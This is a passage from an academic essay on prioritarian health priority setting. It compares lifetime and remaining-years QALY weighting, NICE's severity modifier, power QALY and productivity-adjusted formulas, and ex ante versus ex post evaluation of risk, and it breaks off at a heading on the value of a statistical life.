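*Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* (Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim, 2014) applies the idea to health. It defines the worse off as the people who will have the fewest QALYs over their entire lives. Ottersen supports this definition with a case in which two groups, one aged 40 and the other 70, will die immediately without treatment and live ten more healthy years with it. Ottersen thinks the younger group should have some priority. If only remaining years counted, a planner would be indifferent, because neither group has any left without treatment. Taking the square root of whole lifetimes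 makes the ten extra years count 1.29 times as much for the 40-year-olds as for the 70-year-olds.

Ottersen includes quality as well as length because two people can live for the same number of years, one in perfect health and the other in great pain, and the second is surely worse off. Including quality also reduces an unfairness to disabled people. Suppose two women of 40 will die now unless we treat them, and treatment would give either ten more years. One has always been in full health, while the other has always had a condition with a health weight of 0.6. The disabled woman would gain 6 QALYs and the other woman 10, so under unweighted addition her treatment counts only 60% as much. But she has had 24 QALYs so far, against 40 for the other woman. If we take the square root of lifetime QALYs, which gives priority to people who have fewer, her gain counts 77% as much.

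### People who are badly off now

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected in 1989 that lifetime views ignore inequalities between people who are alive at the same time. Kappel discusses Temkin's version, in which Job1 is healthy, rich and loved for forty years, while Job2 is a sick and penniless beggar. They then change places for another forty years, so their lives are equally good overall. Someone who cares only about lifetime equality has no complaint, even while one of them is sleeping in the street. McKerlie saw a parallel in real societies, where the elderly may be much worse off than the young without this counting as an inequality between whole lives.

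Kappel accepts that the example has force but thinks it supports priority rather than equality. If our concern were the gap between the two men, the levelling-down objection would apply. It seems more natural to think that Job2 needs help because of how badly he is living.

A planner can express this through *time-slice* priority, which transforms each person's welfare in each year and then adds up the years, rather than transforming the lifetime total. Suppose each man has 9 units of welfare a year in his four good decades and 1 in his four bad ones. If the planner takes the square root of each year's welfare, each life scores 40 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 160. If each man had 5 units every year, his lifetime total would still be 400, but the score would rise to about 179, so the planner has a reason to even out each man's welfare over his life.

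However, the planner would also give each man 4.5 units every year instead of the alternation. That scores 170, even though it lowers both lifetime totals to 360. If lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare in each year, this change makes everyone worse off and so violates the Pareto axiom. People often accept a few hard years for a better life overall, and it is difficult to see why a planner should stop them when nobody else is affected.

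Time-slice priority also gives no special weight to early years. If every year is in full health, each adds the same transformed amount, so a life's total is proportional to its length. The planner is again adding up years and is indifferent between A and B. McKerlie's objection is therefore a poor argument for transforming remaining years, because B's short future does not mean B is badly off today.

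Pain relief is a harder case for lifetime views. Suppose two patients, aged 40 and 60, are in equally intense pain, and there is only enough painkiller for one. A planner who uses lifetime QALYs gives it to the 40-year-old, but many people would toss a coin. Ottersen replies that this intuition is weaker when the pain is mild, or when one patient has already spent decades in pain and the other has not. Counting only the future leads to a similar problem. If two patients have the same past and the same pain, but one will live ten more years and the other twenty, the first gets priority for the painkiller.

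This second reply succeeds against the remaining-years reading, but not against the view that only the pain itself should matter. I strongly doubt that a patient's age bears much on who should get morphine.

### Lives with the same total

In *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, Anders Herlitz accepts both priority for the worse off and a focus on complete lives, but argues that lifetime QALYs are a poor measure of who is worse off. The measure depends on two assumptions. *Intertemporal separability* means that a year in a given state of health adds the same amount to the total whatever the rest of the life is like, and *atomism* means that a person's total does not depend on how other people fare.

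Herlitz argues against separability with an example of three people with mental illnesses who each live for 80 years and have 55 QALYs. The first person's illness eases with age, the second's stays the same and the third's gets worse. Herlitz thinks the first is best off and the third worst off. Studies find that people generally prefer sequences that improve over time, including sequences of health states, and the philosopher David Velleman has argued that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of well-being. All three totals are 55, so their square roots are equal and do not reflect any such difference.

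In another example, Herlitz compares two people who each have 35 QALYs, one of whom dies at 40 while the other lives to 80 in much worse health. He finds it absurd to give them equal priority, because the second has had forty more years in which to see children grow up, pursue a passion, and love and be loved.

Most people would probably agree about this case, but those are not benefits of health. If we measured lifetime well-being, we could count them and still add up the years. The case is therefore better evidence that health is an incomplete measure of how well a life goes than that the parts of a life interact. The example of the three people with mental illnesses is better evidence of interaction, although a planner would still need to know how much an improving life is worth.

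Herlitz's argument against atomism is weaker. He compares two groups with identical health, one living among healthier people and the other among less healthy people. He thinks the first group is worse off because health disparities can deprive people of status, opportunity and political influence. But a prioritarian who measures well-being can agree, because these losses lower a person's absolute level of well-being. Herlitz says only that prioritarians should "possibly" reject atomism.

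None of this is a reason to prefer remaining years. Herlitz suggests replacing lifetime QALYs with a weighted version, or with a measure that includes the value of different life shapes. If everyone is always in full health, the order of the years doesn't affect their health, so his objection to separability does not apply.

### Age as a sign of who is worse off

A health service rarely knows a patient's lifetime well-being, or even their lifetime QALYs, but it nearly always knows their age. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that old age is a poor sign of having had a good life, because lifetime totals differ more between people as they get older.

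In his example, one person averages 0.95 QALYs a year and another averages 0.6. The gap between them is 0.35 QALYs after one year and 31.5 by age 90, when they have 85.5 and 54. The healthier person reaches 54 QALYs by age 57. If that person were about to die at 57 and the other at 90, a planner who took the square root of lifetime QALYs would give extra time almost the same weight for both. A planner who took the square root of years lived would give it 1.26 times as much weight for the 57-year-old.

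The gap often has unjust causes, such as racism, sexism or poverty. Davies thinks that giving older patients low priority would compound these injustices, since some of the people who lost out would be those who had already had the worst lives. But a child who dies at 2 has had at most two QALYs, however privileged the family. Davies concludes that if age should affect priority at all, it should do so by raising the priority of the very young and treating everyone else alike. (Whether newborns should come before older children is a further question.)

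The power function partly fits this conclusion, because it gives most of its priority to children. With the square root, extra time for someone who would die at 60 counts only 1.15 times as much as for someone who would die at 80, although Davies would remove even that difference.

Govind Persad and Steven Joffe defend age-based priority by arguing that injustice also shortens lives. They point out that 78% of the Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19 were from minorities. Since disadvantaged people are less likely to reach old age, saving younger patients can benefit the disadvantaged as a group. Davies replies that disadvantage also makes lives worse for people who do reach old age. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the disease and the society. Neither is a reason to use age when better information about a patient's life is available.

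### Counting the past and the present

A planner can combine lifetime priority with concern for people who are suffering now. Kappel points out that someone who favours lifetime equality could treat the relief of suffering as a separate aim and give some weight to each. His only general objection is that two principles are less simple than one. That seems a minor drawback if a single principle gives the wrong answer about morphine.

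The health economist Erik Nord takes a position between the two readings. He accepts that the number of years a person has already lived can be relevant, and he counts the quality of their future years but not of their past ones. Ottersen finds this hard to defend, because a health service that trades length against quality for future years needs a reason not to do the same for past years. Suppose a treatment would give one QALY to each person in two groups of 70-year-olds, one disabled from birth and the other always healthy. Ottersen would give the first group some priority, whereas Nord would treat the groups alike.

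The planner could also match the reading to the benefit. If a treatment extends life, the planner would look at how long each person will have lived, and if it relieves pain, at how bad the pain is. This handles the clearest cases of each kind, but many treatments do both, so the planner would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration. If we multiplied the two sets of weights for A and B, extra time for A would count 1.12 times as much as for B. Other ways of combining the weights could favour B, and the axioms of the power function do not determine which to use.

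### England's severity modifier

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new treatments for the health service in England. It normally gives every QALY the same weight, but its committees can give more weight to QALYs for patients with severe conditions. NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose under standard care. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, minus the number that patients with the condition can expect. The *proportional shortfall* is that difference as a share of the first number.

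| Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 QALYs | 1 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 1.2 |
| At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs | 1.7 |

If the two shortfalls point to different weights, the higher one applies. A shortfall exactly on a boundary also gets the higher weight.

Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, confirms that the calculation leaves out past health. In his simplified example, which omits discounting, healthy people live to 80, and a disease that strikes at 20 halves quality of life and causes death at 70. Patients can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so the absolute shortfall is 35 and the proportional shortfall is 0.58. In practice, NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to about 13 and the weight from 1.7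 to 1.2.

The next table applies the rule to A, B and two more patients, C and D. It assumes that people without an illness live to 80 in full health, and that all four patients are in full health until they die.

| Patient | Age | Years left | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 16.6 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 8.5 | 0.34 | 1 |
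| D | 70 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

A gets more weight than B even though A has more years left, because NICE compares A with healthy 20-year-olds, who have much longer to live than healthy 70-year-olds. Age therefore affects the weight even though past years do not count. But D, who will die at 71, gets more weight than C, who will die at 45. If the square root were applied to whole lifetimes, extra time would instead count 1.26 times as much for C as for D. The severity modifier matches neither reading of t, because it measures how far people fall short of what is normal at their age.

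In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues examined 555 NICE decisions from 2009 to 2024 and found that absolute and proportional shortfall affect different age groups. Among the decisions used to design the rule, all those with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs involved patients with a starting age below 20. From about age 62, the general population can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs, so older patients can normally qualify for a severity weight only through proportional shortfall. Proportional shortfall was highest on average soon after 60.

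NICE chose the cut-offs and weights to keep the average weight about the same as under the "end of life" rule, which the modifier replaced in 2022. It did not derive them from a view about how much priority the worse off should get, so they are poor evidence for any particular exponent. The old rule gave a weight of around 1.7 to treatments that added at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. Wailoo and colleagues report that the average weight was 1.116 in the earlier decisions and 1.125 in the later ones, so it has stayed about the same, as NICE intended.

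For highly specialised technologies, which mostly treat very rare diseases, NICE does not use the severity modifier but can give extra weight to large gains. The weight is 1 for gains of up to 10 QALYs per patient and rises to 3 for gains of 30 or more. A gain of 30 QALYs therefore counts nine times as much as a gain of 10, whereas it would count only 1.7 times as much if gains were valued by the square root of years gained.

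The severity weights may change. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a study of public preferences that could inform them began its main phase in January 2026, and the final report should follow by the end of 2027.

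## Combining lifetime with health and productivity

After deciding what t measures, a planner must still decide how illness affects the score. The theorem that derives power functions from scale independence leaves this open, because it applies the axiom only to people in full health. It represents everyone else by a healthy years equivalent, f(a, t), which can depend on the length of an illness in almost any way. For example, a woman might think 40 years with chronic pain are as good as 25 healthy years, and 10 years with it as good as 4. A planner who adopts her figures can score the longer life as 25^γ and the shorter one as 4^γ without violating any of the theorem's axioms.

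### Scale independence for every health state

Full *time scale independence* extends the axiom to illness. It requires that multiplying all lifetimes by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged, whatever each person's health. A planner cannot accept both this axiom and the woman's figures. If 10 years with the pain are as good as 4 healthy years, the axiom implies that 40 years with the pain are as good as 16 healthy years, not 25.

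The same step works for any illness. Let v(a) be the number of healthy years that are as good as one year in state a. Multiplying both by t, we find that t years in this state are as good as v(a)t healthy years. The healthy years equivalent is therefore an ordinary QALY total with v(a) as the health weight. Scale independence among healthy people means that the planner applies a power to this total, so each person contributes

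(v(a)t)^γ = v(a)^γ t^γ.

If we write q(a) for v(a)^γ, we get q(a)t^γ, the power QALY formula. Hougaard and colleagues finish their proof with this substitution. Hansen and colleagues (2026) do the same in a model where the weight also depends on productivity.

For individuals, economists call the corresponding assumption *constant proportional trade-off*: somebody who would give up 2 years out of 10 to be free of an illness would also give up 8 out of 40. Experiments give it mixed support. Hougaard and colleagues note that the violations mostly depend on the person and the context, and think the assumption is more acceptable for a planner than for individuals. Using it for a planner is reasonable if the violations roughly cancel out. But if most people get used to an illness, as the woman does, a planner who assumes proportionality will overstate how bad it is to live with it for decades.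 If most people can bear a state for a month but not for ten years, the planner will understate how bad the ten years are. The full axiom therefore combines a moral premise about priority with an empirical one about illness. Someone who accepts only the moral premise can keep f(a, t)^γ, but has to find out how good each state is at many durations.

### The order of weighting and transforming

An ordinary QALY weight, v, is the number of healthy years that are as good as one year in a given health state. The weight q is the transformed contribution of a life in that state divided by the transformed contribution of an equally long healthy life. The formulas q·t^γ and (v·t)^γ are therefore equivalent only if q = v^γ.

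Published QALY weights are normally values of v, since analysts multiply them by years. A planner who uses a published weight of 0.5 as q, with γ = 0.5, treats a life in that state as worth a quarter of its length in full health instead of half. In general, a weight of q makes each year in the state worth q^(1/γ) healthy years.

| Weight put straight into q | Healthy years per year at γ = 0.8 | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.2 |
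|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The error is small when illness is mild and the exponent is near 1. At γ = 0.2, however, 80 years at a weight of 0.5 would be only as good as 2.5 healthy years.

Some survey questions measure q directly. In a *person trade-off*, which Hansen and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, respondents compare 1,000 people who each get one year in full health with x people who each get one year in state a. If they think the two options equally good, the weight is 1,000/x. Everyone gets the same length of time, so the transformed length cancels out and the weight equals q. A planner with v = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 would give x = 1,414, because q is then 0.71. Without a transformation, x would be 2,000. A planner who uses this method should therefore not raise the result to the power γ again. Hansen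 and colleagues acknowledge that the method's descriptive validity is highly questionable.

The weights can be converted only because the function is a power. Hougaard and colleagues characterise two broader families: q(a)w(t), which transforms time and then applies the health weight, and g(v(a)t), which transforms the QALY total. If g(t) = 1 − e^(−0.02t) and v(a) = 0.5, a life in health state a contributes 52% as much as a healthy life of the same length when both last 10 years, and 69% as much when both last 80. No single q can reproduce both figures, so a planner who uses the exponential has to choose between the two families.

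### What an extra year is worth to someone who is ill

Suppose a healthy man and an ill man would both live t years, and we can give either of them one more year in his present state. The healthy man's extra year adds (t + 1)^γ − t^γ, and the ill man's adds v^γ times as much, whatever the value of t.

We can split this factor into two parts, v × v^(γ−1). The first is below 1 because a year of illness is a smaller gain than a healthy year. The second is above 1 because the ill man has fewer healthy years in total, which gives him priority. With v = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the parts are 0.5 and 1.41, and their product is 0.71. A planner who uses 0.5 directly as q leaves out the second part, and so gives the ill man no priority for being ill. The ill man's year then counts half as much as the healthy man's at every positive exponent, however strongly the planner favours short lives.

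| Function of v·t, with v = 0.5 | An extra year for the ill man, relative to the healthy man |
|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.50 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.57 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Logarithm | 1 |
| −1/(v·t) | 2 |

Under the logarithm, the smaller gain and the greater priority cancel exactly. Since log(vt) = log v + log t, the health weight adds the same constant before and after the extra year. Under negative powers, the greater priority outweighs the smaller gain, so the ill man's year counts for more. With an exponent of −1, it counts 1/v times as much.

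Putting v directly into q is even worse with a negative power. The ill man would contribute −0.5/t and the healthy man −1/t, so the ill man would score higher, and making somebody ill would count as an improvement. The correct weight in this case is v^(−1) = 2.

### Equal entitlement to continued life

Many people object to any factor below 1. The US Affordable Care Act bars Medicare from using comparative-effectiveness evidence to treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2022), in *Entitlements to continued life and the evaluation of population health*, quote this clause and examine the implications of several versions of the idea behind it. They had already found that an unrestricted equal entitlement, under which it never matters who gets the extra years, requires a planner to count total years and ignore illness.

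A principle that strong also rules out favouring the shorter-lived, so a prioritarian would naturally restrict it to people with equal lifetimes. If two people would otherwise live equally long, it does not matter which of them gets extra years, whatever their health. This restricted principle permits a concave function of time, but it still removes all concern for illness. Suppose Ann and Ben both have no lifetime, and one of them can have ten years. Ann would spend them in full health and Ben in pain. The principle makes these options equally good, so ten years in pain must be as good as ten healthy years. The same holds for any other length of time and any other illness, so the planner has to add up g(t) across people, whatever their health.

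An axiom designed to favour people who are ill has the same result. Under *worst-off priority*, extra years for one person are at least as good as the same extra years for a healthy person who would live at least as long. This makes Ben's ten years in pain at least as good as Ann's ten healthy years. The basic axioms imply that they cannot be better, so they are equally good. In a 2015 version of the paper, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal called the axiom "disability priority". That name makes the result more awkward, because a planner who adopts the axiom to help disabled people has no reason to treat the conditions that disable them. One-sided time invariance avoids this result because it compares only healthy people.

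Both results depend on lifetimes of zero. If every lifetime is positive, the argument about Ann and Ben cannot be made, and the logarithm satisfies both principles without ignoring illness. An extra year counts equally for two people with the same lifetime, but relieving a state with v = 0.5 is as good as doubling the person's lifetime. The multiplicative QALY model that Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal proposed in 2014 has this property. The logarithm's drawback is the extreme weight it gives to time just after birth.

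With a positive exponent, illness lowers the weight of extra time, though a large enough difference in lifetimes can make up for it. The ill person's extra time counts for more once the healthy person's lifetime is more than v^(−γ/(1−γ)) times as long. At v = 0.5, this threshold is 2 times as long for γ = 0.5, but 16 times as long for γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8, a little more time for an ill child who would otherwise die at 5 therefore counts only as much as the same time for a healthy person who would otherwise die at 80. Few people who want to give priority to the worse off would be happy with that, which is a good reason to doubt that an exponent of 0.8 is a safe compromise.

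### The five-person example

The conversion also matters in an example where Hansen and colleagues compare their formulas by ranking two distributions, Ω and Φ, of five people each. One person has 40 years in full health in both distributions, and another has no lifetime in either, so the ranking depends only on the other three. In Ω, these three live for 5, 5 and 20 years in full health. In Φ, each lives for 10 years with slight problems in their usual activities, a state with a weight of 0.95 in a published set of values for England.

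Hansen and colleagues use q = 0.95 at every exponent. Ω is then at least as good as Φ if

2 × 5^γ + 20^γ ≥ 3 × 0.95 × 10^γ.

Dividing by 10^γ and writing x for 2^γ turns this into x + 2/x ≥ 2.85. The two sides are equal at x = 1.25 and x = 1.6, which correspond to γ = 0.32 and γ = 0.68. The planner prefers Ω below 0.32, Φ between the two values, and Ω again above 0.68.

Hansen and colleagues explain that high exponents favour Ω because it contains more healthy time, which is correct, since the three people have 30 healthy years in Ω and 28.5 QALYs in Φ. They also explain that low exponents favour Ω because they put great weight on short lives and Ω has very short-lived people. This cannot be right, because priority for the people who die at 5 is a reason to prefer Φ, where nobody with any lifetime dies before 10. If the state in Φ were full health, moving five years from the longest life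 in Ω to each of the two shortest would produce Φ, so by the Pigou–Dalton principle Φ would be better at every exponent between 0 and 1.

Ω wins at low exponents because the meaning of 0.95 changes. As γ approaches zero, t^γ approaches 1 for every positive lifetime, so the length of a life hardly matters, while the penalty for illness stays at 5%. At γ = 0.2, the planner treats slight problems with usual activities as equivalent to losing 23% of a person's lifetime. If 0.95 is an ordinary QALY weight, the planner should use q = 0.95^γ, so that ten years in the state are always as good as 9.5 healthy years. The table gives each of the three people's equivalent healthy lifetime.

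| Exponent γ | Ω | Φ with q = 0.95 | Φ with q = 0.95^γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.11 | 5.99 | 9.50 |
| 0.2 | 8.29 | 7.74 | 9.50 |
| 0.5 | 8.89 | 9.03 | 9.50 |
| 0.8 | 9.54 | 9.38 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

With the converted weight, the ranking changes only once, near γ = 0.78, because the figure for Ω rises steadily with the exponent while the figure for Φ stays the same. As expected, a planner who gives strong priority to short lives chooses Φ, and one who comes close to simply adding up years chooses Ω.

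Lowering γ while keeping q fixed changes two judgements at once: how much priority short lives get and how many healthy years a year of illness is worth. Someone could defend the fixed weight of 0.95 on the grounds that it came from a person trade-off. The double change would then be real, but it would still have nothing to do with the people who die at 5.

### Adding productivity

Workplace safety programmes affect people's ability to work as well as their health, and researchers who evaluate them often count *productivity-adjusted life years* (PALYs). A PALY is a year of life multiplied by a productivity level p, from 0 for no productivity to 1 for the maximum. Analysts can base p on sick days, reduced performance at work, early exit from the workforce or relative earnings. Hansen and colleagues prefer a broad interpretation of productivity that includes domestic work, because they think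 it ethically questionable to rank people by their monetary value to society.

In the 2026 model, each person has a health state a, a productivity level p and a lifetime t. The basic axioms, together with Pigou–Dalton for lifetimes and full scale independence, lead to each person contributing φ(a, p)t^γ to the social evaluation, where φ is a weight between 0 and 1. Further axioms determine how φ depends on productivity.

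| Contribution | Further axioms | Weight of a healthy person with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| q(a)t^γ | Productivity is irrelevant | 1 |
| r(a)t^γ + s(a)p t^γ | Productivity invariance | r for full health |
| σq(a)t^γ + (1 − σ)p t^γ | Productivity invariance, even between people in different health | σ |
| q(a)p t^γ | Productivity invariance; the lifetimes of unproductive people are irrelevant | 0 |
| p t^γ | As in the row above; health is irrelevant | 0 |
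| q(a)p^η t^γ | Productivity scale independence; Pigou–Dalton for productivity | 0 |

Under *productivity invariance*, if two people have the same health and lifetime, it does not matter which of them becomes more productive by a given amount. As with time invariance, equal increases in productivity must then add equal amounts to φ, so φ is linear in p, with intercept r(a) and slope s(a). If the lifetimes of unproductive people are irrelevant, the intercept is zero. If instead invariance also holds between people in different health states, the slope is the same for every state, and φ becomes a weighted average of health and productivity.

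The formula with two exponents gives priority to the less productive, unlike one that is linear in productivity. Under its Pigou–Dalton axiom, moving productivity from a more productive person to a less productive one is an improvement if both are healthy and live equally long. Under productivity scale independence, multiplying everyone's productivity by the same number below 1 leaves the ranking unchanged. Together, these axioms lead to a second power, p^η, with η between 0 and 1. Hansen and colleagues write ε for η. In Atkinson's terms, the inequality aversion for productivity is 1 − η, so a lower η gives more priority to the less productive. With η = 0.5, two people with productivity 0.2 and 0.8 have a combined weight of 1.34, compared with 1.41 for two people at 0.5. The planner can choose η and γ separately. Setting them equal gives q(a)(pt)^γ, which applies the power to PALYs instead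 of years.

Here too, it matters whether we apply the power before or after weighting by productivity. If we score the five-person example by p t^γ, only people with some productivity count. Apart from the person with 40 years, Ω has two such people, who each live for 5 years at p = 0.5, and Φ has one, who lives for 10 years at p = 0.71. The planner prefers Ω up to γ = 0.5 under this score, and up to γ = 0.67 if we apply the power to each person's PALYs instead.

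### People who cannot work

Neither calculation gives any weight to the life of the person in Ω who lives for 20 healthy years with no productivity, so the score would be the same if that person died at birth. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that many people may find this unacceptable, and that anyone who does must reject the product of health, productivity and time. In 2026 they added that valuing productivity could favour people of working age over the retired, the disabled and the disadvantaged.

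They suggest that a small second exponent, η, can limit the influence of productivity, and it does for people who can work at least a little. With η = 0.2, an extra year for a person at half productivity counts 87% as much as for a fully productive person of the same health and lifetime, and for a person at 1% productivity it counts 40% as much. But for people with zero productivity, whom the objection is about, an extra year counts for nothing, however small η is.

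The weighted average avoids this because a healthy person who cannot work keeps a weight of σ. Hansen and colleagues propose asking the public how many years for a fully productive person would be as good as one year for an unproductive person. Suppose, in a simplified version where both people are healthy, the answer is half a year. Then σ is 0.5 for a planner who adds up years, and 0.5^γ, or about 0.71, for one who uses the square root (γ = 0.5).

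Even then, an extra year for a retired woman counts less than one for a working woman with the same health and lifetime. A planner can justify giving less weight to a year in pain because it benefits the person who lives it less. This justification doesn't extend to productivity, since the retired woman may enjoy her year just as much and only the benefit to others is smaller. On Parfit's and Adler's view, the planner should count that benefit in the lives of the people who receive it, with more weight if they are badly off, instead of valuing her year less because of it.

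Hansen and colleagues include productivity because a study that looks only at health will miss much of what a workplace programme achieves. They also present their combined measures as an alternative to giving extra weight to younger patients, since treating retired people does not affect the labour market. But this reason for favouring the young differs from the prioritarian one, and it does not apply to a woman of 30 who will never be able to work.

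Analysts have traditionally accounted for productivity by subtracting the extra earnings from the cost of treatment. Doing this while also using PALYs counts the same gain twice. Hansen and colleagues warn of this, and of health measures that already include people's ability to work. Their own example may also double count, because the questionnaire behind the 0.95 includes work among "usual activities". If slight problems with work have already lowered a person's health weight, multiplying by productivity counts those problems twice.

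## Priority to the young when lifetimes are uncertain

Planners rarely know how long a person will live. Vaccines, operations and safer roads change people's chances of dying, so a planner who uses a power function must decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over the possible lifetimes.

Suppose a newborn girl has a heart defect. If surgeons operate, she has an even chance of living to 80 and an even chance of dying at once. If they do not, she will live to 35. In *ex ante* evaluation, the planner transforms each person's expected lifetime, whereas in *ex post* evaluation, the planner transforms each possible lifetime and then takes the expectation. With γ = 0.5, *ex ante* evaluation favors surgery and *ex post* evaluation favors not operating.

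| | Expected years | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 40 | √40 = 6.32 | (√0 + √80)/2 = 4.47 |
| No operation | 35 | √35 = 5.92 | √35 = 5.92 |

The ex post planner considers the operation only as good as 20 certain years, since √20 is also 4.47, and would operate only with an exponent above about 0.84. The ex ante planner would operate at any positive exponent, because a higher expected lifetime always has a higher score when a choice affects one person. The curve affects this planner's decisions only when they require comparing different people.

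### What each order gives up

In a later article, Adler explains the choice with two axioms that no prioritarian rule can satisfy together. A policy is better under *Ex Ante Pareto* if it gives somebody higher expected well-being and nobody lower. It is better under *Dominance* if every possible outcome of the policy is better than every possible outcome of the alternative.

To see why, suppose one policy will let one of two people live to 70 and the other to 30, with each equally likely to get the longer life. A second policy will let both live to 48. Each person expects 50 years under the first policy, so Ex Ante Pareto favours it. But the square roots of 70 and 30 add up to 13.84, while those of two lifetimes of 48 add up to 13.86. A planner who values lifetimes by their square roots therefore knows that the second policy will have the better outcome, whoever would get the longer life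 under the first. The ex post planner chooses the second policy and violates Ex Ante Pareto. The ex ante planner adds up the square roots of expected lifetimes, which gives 14.14 for the first policy, and so chooses it and violates Dominance.

Every rule that satisfies Pigou–Dalton faces this conflict, including egalitarian ones. Simply adding up years avoids it, because the first policy produces 100 years and the second 96 whatever happens. Adler accepts that some people will see this as a strong argument for utilitarianism. He finds Dominance compelling and Ex Ante Pareto less so, since at least one of the two people would prefer the second policy if they knew how things would turn out.

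The best argument for ex ante evaluation is that people care about having a fair chance. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, imagines that Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless cured, but a doctor can cure only one of them, who will then live to 80. Parfit thinks the doctor should toss a coin. An ex post planner has no reason to, because the outcome is equally good whoever lives. An ex ante planner does, because tossing the coin gives each person an expected lifespan of 60 and scores 2√60 = 15.49, while curing Jack without a toss scores √80 + √40 = 15.27. However, this planner would still toss the coin if the delay it caused meant that the winner lived only to 78. Whoever won would then die two years earlier than necessary, and the loser would still die at 40.

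Ex post evaluation still satisfies a weaker form of Ex Ante Pareto. The ex post planner prefers one policy to another if it gives everybody at least as good a chance of living past every age, and somebody a better chance of living past some age. The heart operation does not meet this condition, because it halves the girl's chance of reaching 35. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, prove that this weaker form of Pareto and a version of Dominance, with a few technical axioms, imply ranking policies by the expected sum of transformed well-being. This is the ex post form, although their axioms do not require the transformation to be concave.

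An example by the economist Roger Myerson, adapted to lifetimes, illustrates a cost of both ex ante and ex post evaluation. In the first case, two people will either both live to 80 or both die at birth, with equal chances. In the second, exactly one of them will live to 80. Each person has an even chance of reaching 80 in both cases, so ex ante and ex post planners are indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the first case because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else.

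A third method can capture this preference. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the lifetime that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averages these lifetimes over the outcomes. In Myerson's example, the shared fate gives 80 or 0, an average of 40, while the other option always gives 20. The method satisfies Dominance, and if the girl with the heart defect were the only person in the population, the planner would operate, because the figure is 40 with the operation and 35 without it. But if the population also includes a man who will live to 80 whatever happens, the figures become 50 and 55.2, so the planner would not operate. Ex ante and ex post planners can ignore the man, because they need to know only each affected person's chances, which they can estimate from survival statistics. Adler prefers ex post evaluation to this third method mainly for that reason.

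### The social value of risk reduction

The 2021 study by Adler and colleagues examines how both orders value saving people of different ages. In their model, a person has some chance of surviving each year of life and an income in every year she survives. Her lifetime well-being is the sum of her well-being in each year. The *social value of risk reduction* is the amount that the planner's score rises for each unit by which her current risk of death falls. It takes a different form under each rule:

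- For a utilitarian, it is her expected lifetime well-being if she survives this year, minus her lifetime well-being if she dies now.
- For an ex ante prioritarian, it is the utilitarian value multiplied by g′(V), the slope of the transformation function at her expected lifetime well-being, V.
- For an ex post prioritarian, it is the expected value of her *transformed* lifetime well-being if she survives, minus its transformed value if she dies now.

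Suppose every year is equally good, so that we can measure well-being in years. Two women, aged 20 and 60, each face a tiny risk of dying today. If the older woman survives today, she will live to 80. If the younger one does, she has a 90% chance of living to 80 and a 10% chance of dying at 40. Surviving today is then worth 56 expected years to the younger woman and 20 to the older one.

Adler and colleagues split the utilitarian difference, here 36 years, into two terms. The *duration* term is positive because the younger woman can expect to live 38 years between 20 and 60, ages the older woman has already lived through. The *risk* term is negative because the younger woman might not reach 60, so she can expect only 18 of the 20 years between 60 and 80, two fewer than the older woman. If income rises steeply with age, those later years may be so much better that the risk term outweighs the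 duration term, and a utilitarian would save the older woman. This cannot happen if neither income nor the chance of surviving each year rises with age.

Prioritarians add a third term, *priority for the young*. In the ex ante version, this term equals the older woman's utilitarian value multiplied by the difference between the two slopes. The table shows the result when the transformation is the square root.

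| Rule | Value for the woman of 20 | Value for the woman of 60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 56 | 20 | 2.80 |
| Ex ante, γ = 0.5 | 3.21 | 1.12 | 2.87 |
| Ex post, γ = 0.5 | 4.21 | 1.20 | 3.51 |

Both prioritarian ratios exceed the utilitarian one, as the study's proof about strictly concave functions implies. Adler and colleagues call the percentage difference the "fair innings premium". Here it is 25% under ex post evaluation but less than 3% under ex ante evaluation. The ex ante premium is small because the women's expected lifetimes, 76 and 80, are almost the same.

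The ratio is a better guide to priority than the study's division of the ex post difference. The third term in that division is the transformed value of the older woman's life so far minus that of the younger woman's, or √60 − √20. If the planner added up years without transforming them, this term would be 60 − 20 = 40, so it cannot measure priority alone.

The ex ante premium also depends on how much danger people are already in. If both women were almost certain to die today, their expected lifetimes would be close to 20 and 60, and the ex ante ratio for a small improvement in their chances would rise to 4.85, while the ex post ratio would stay at 3.51. An ex ante planner would value the same small improvement for the younger woman about twice as highly if she were close to death as if she were healthy. This fits the common feeling that we should help people in immediate danger first, but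 it makes the ex ante weight for youth unstable. If a treatment instead took both women from certain death to certain survival, the ex ante and ex post ratios would be nearly the same, at 3.54 and 3.51.

### American incomes and the value of a statistical life

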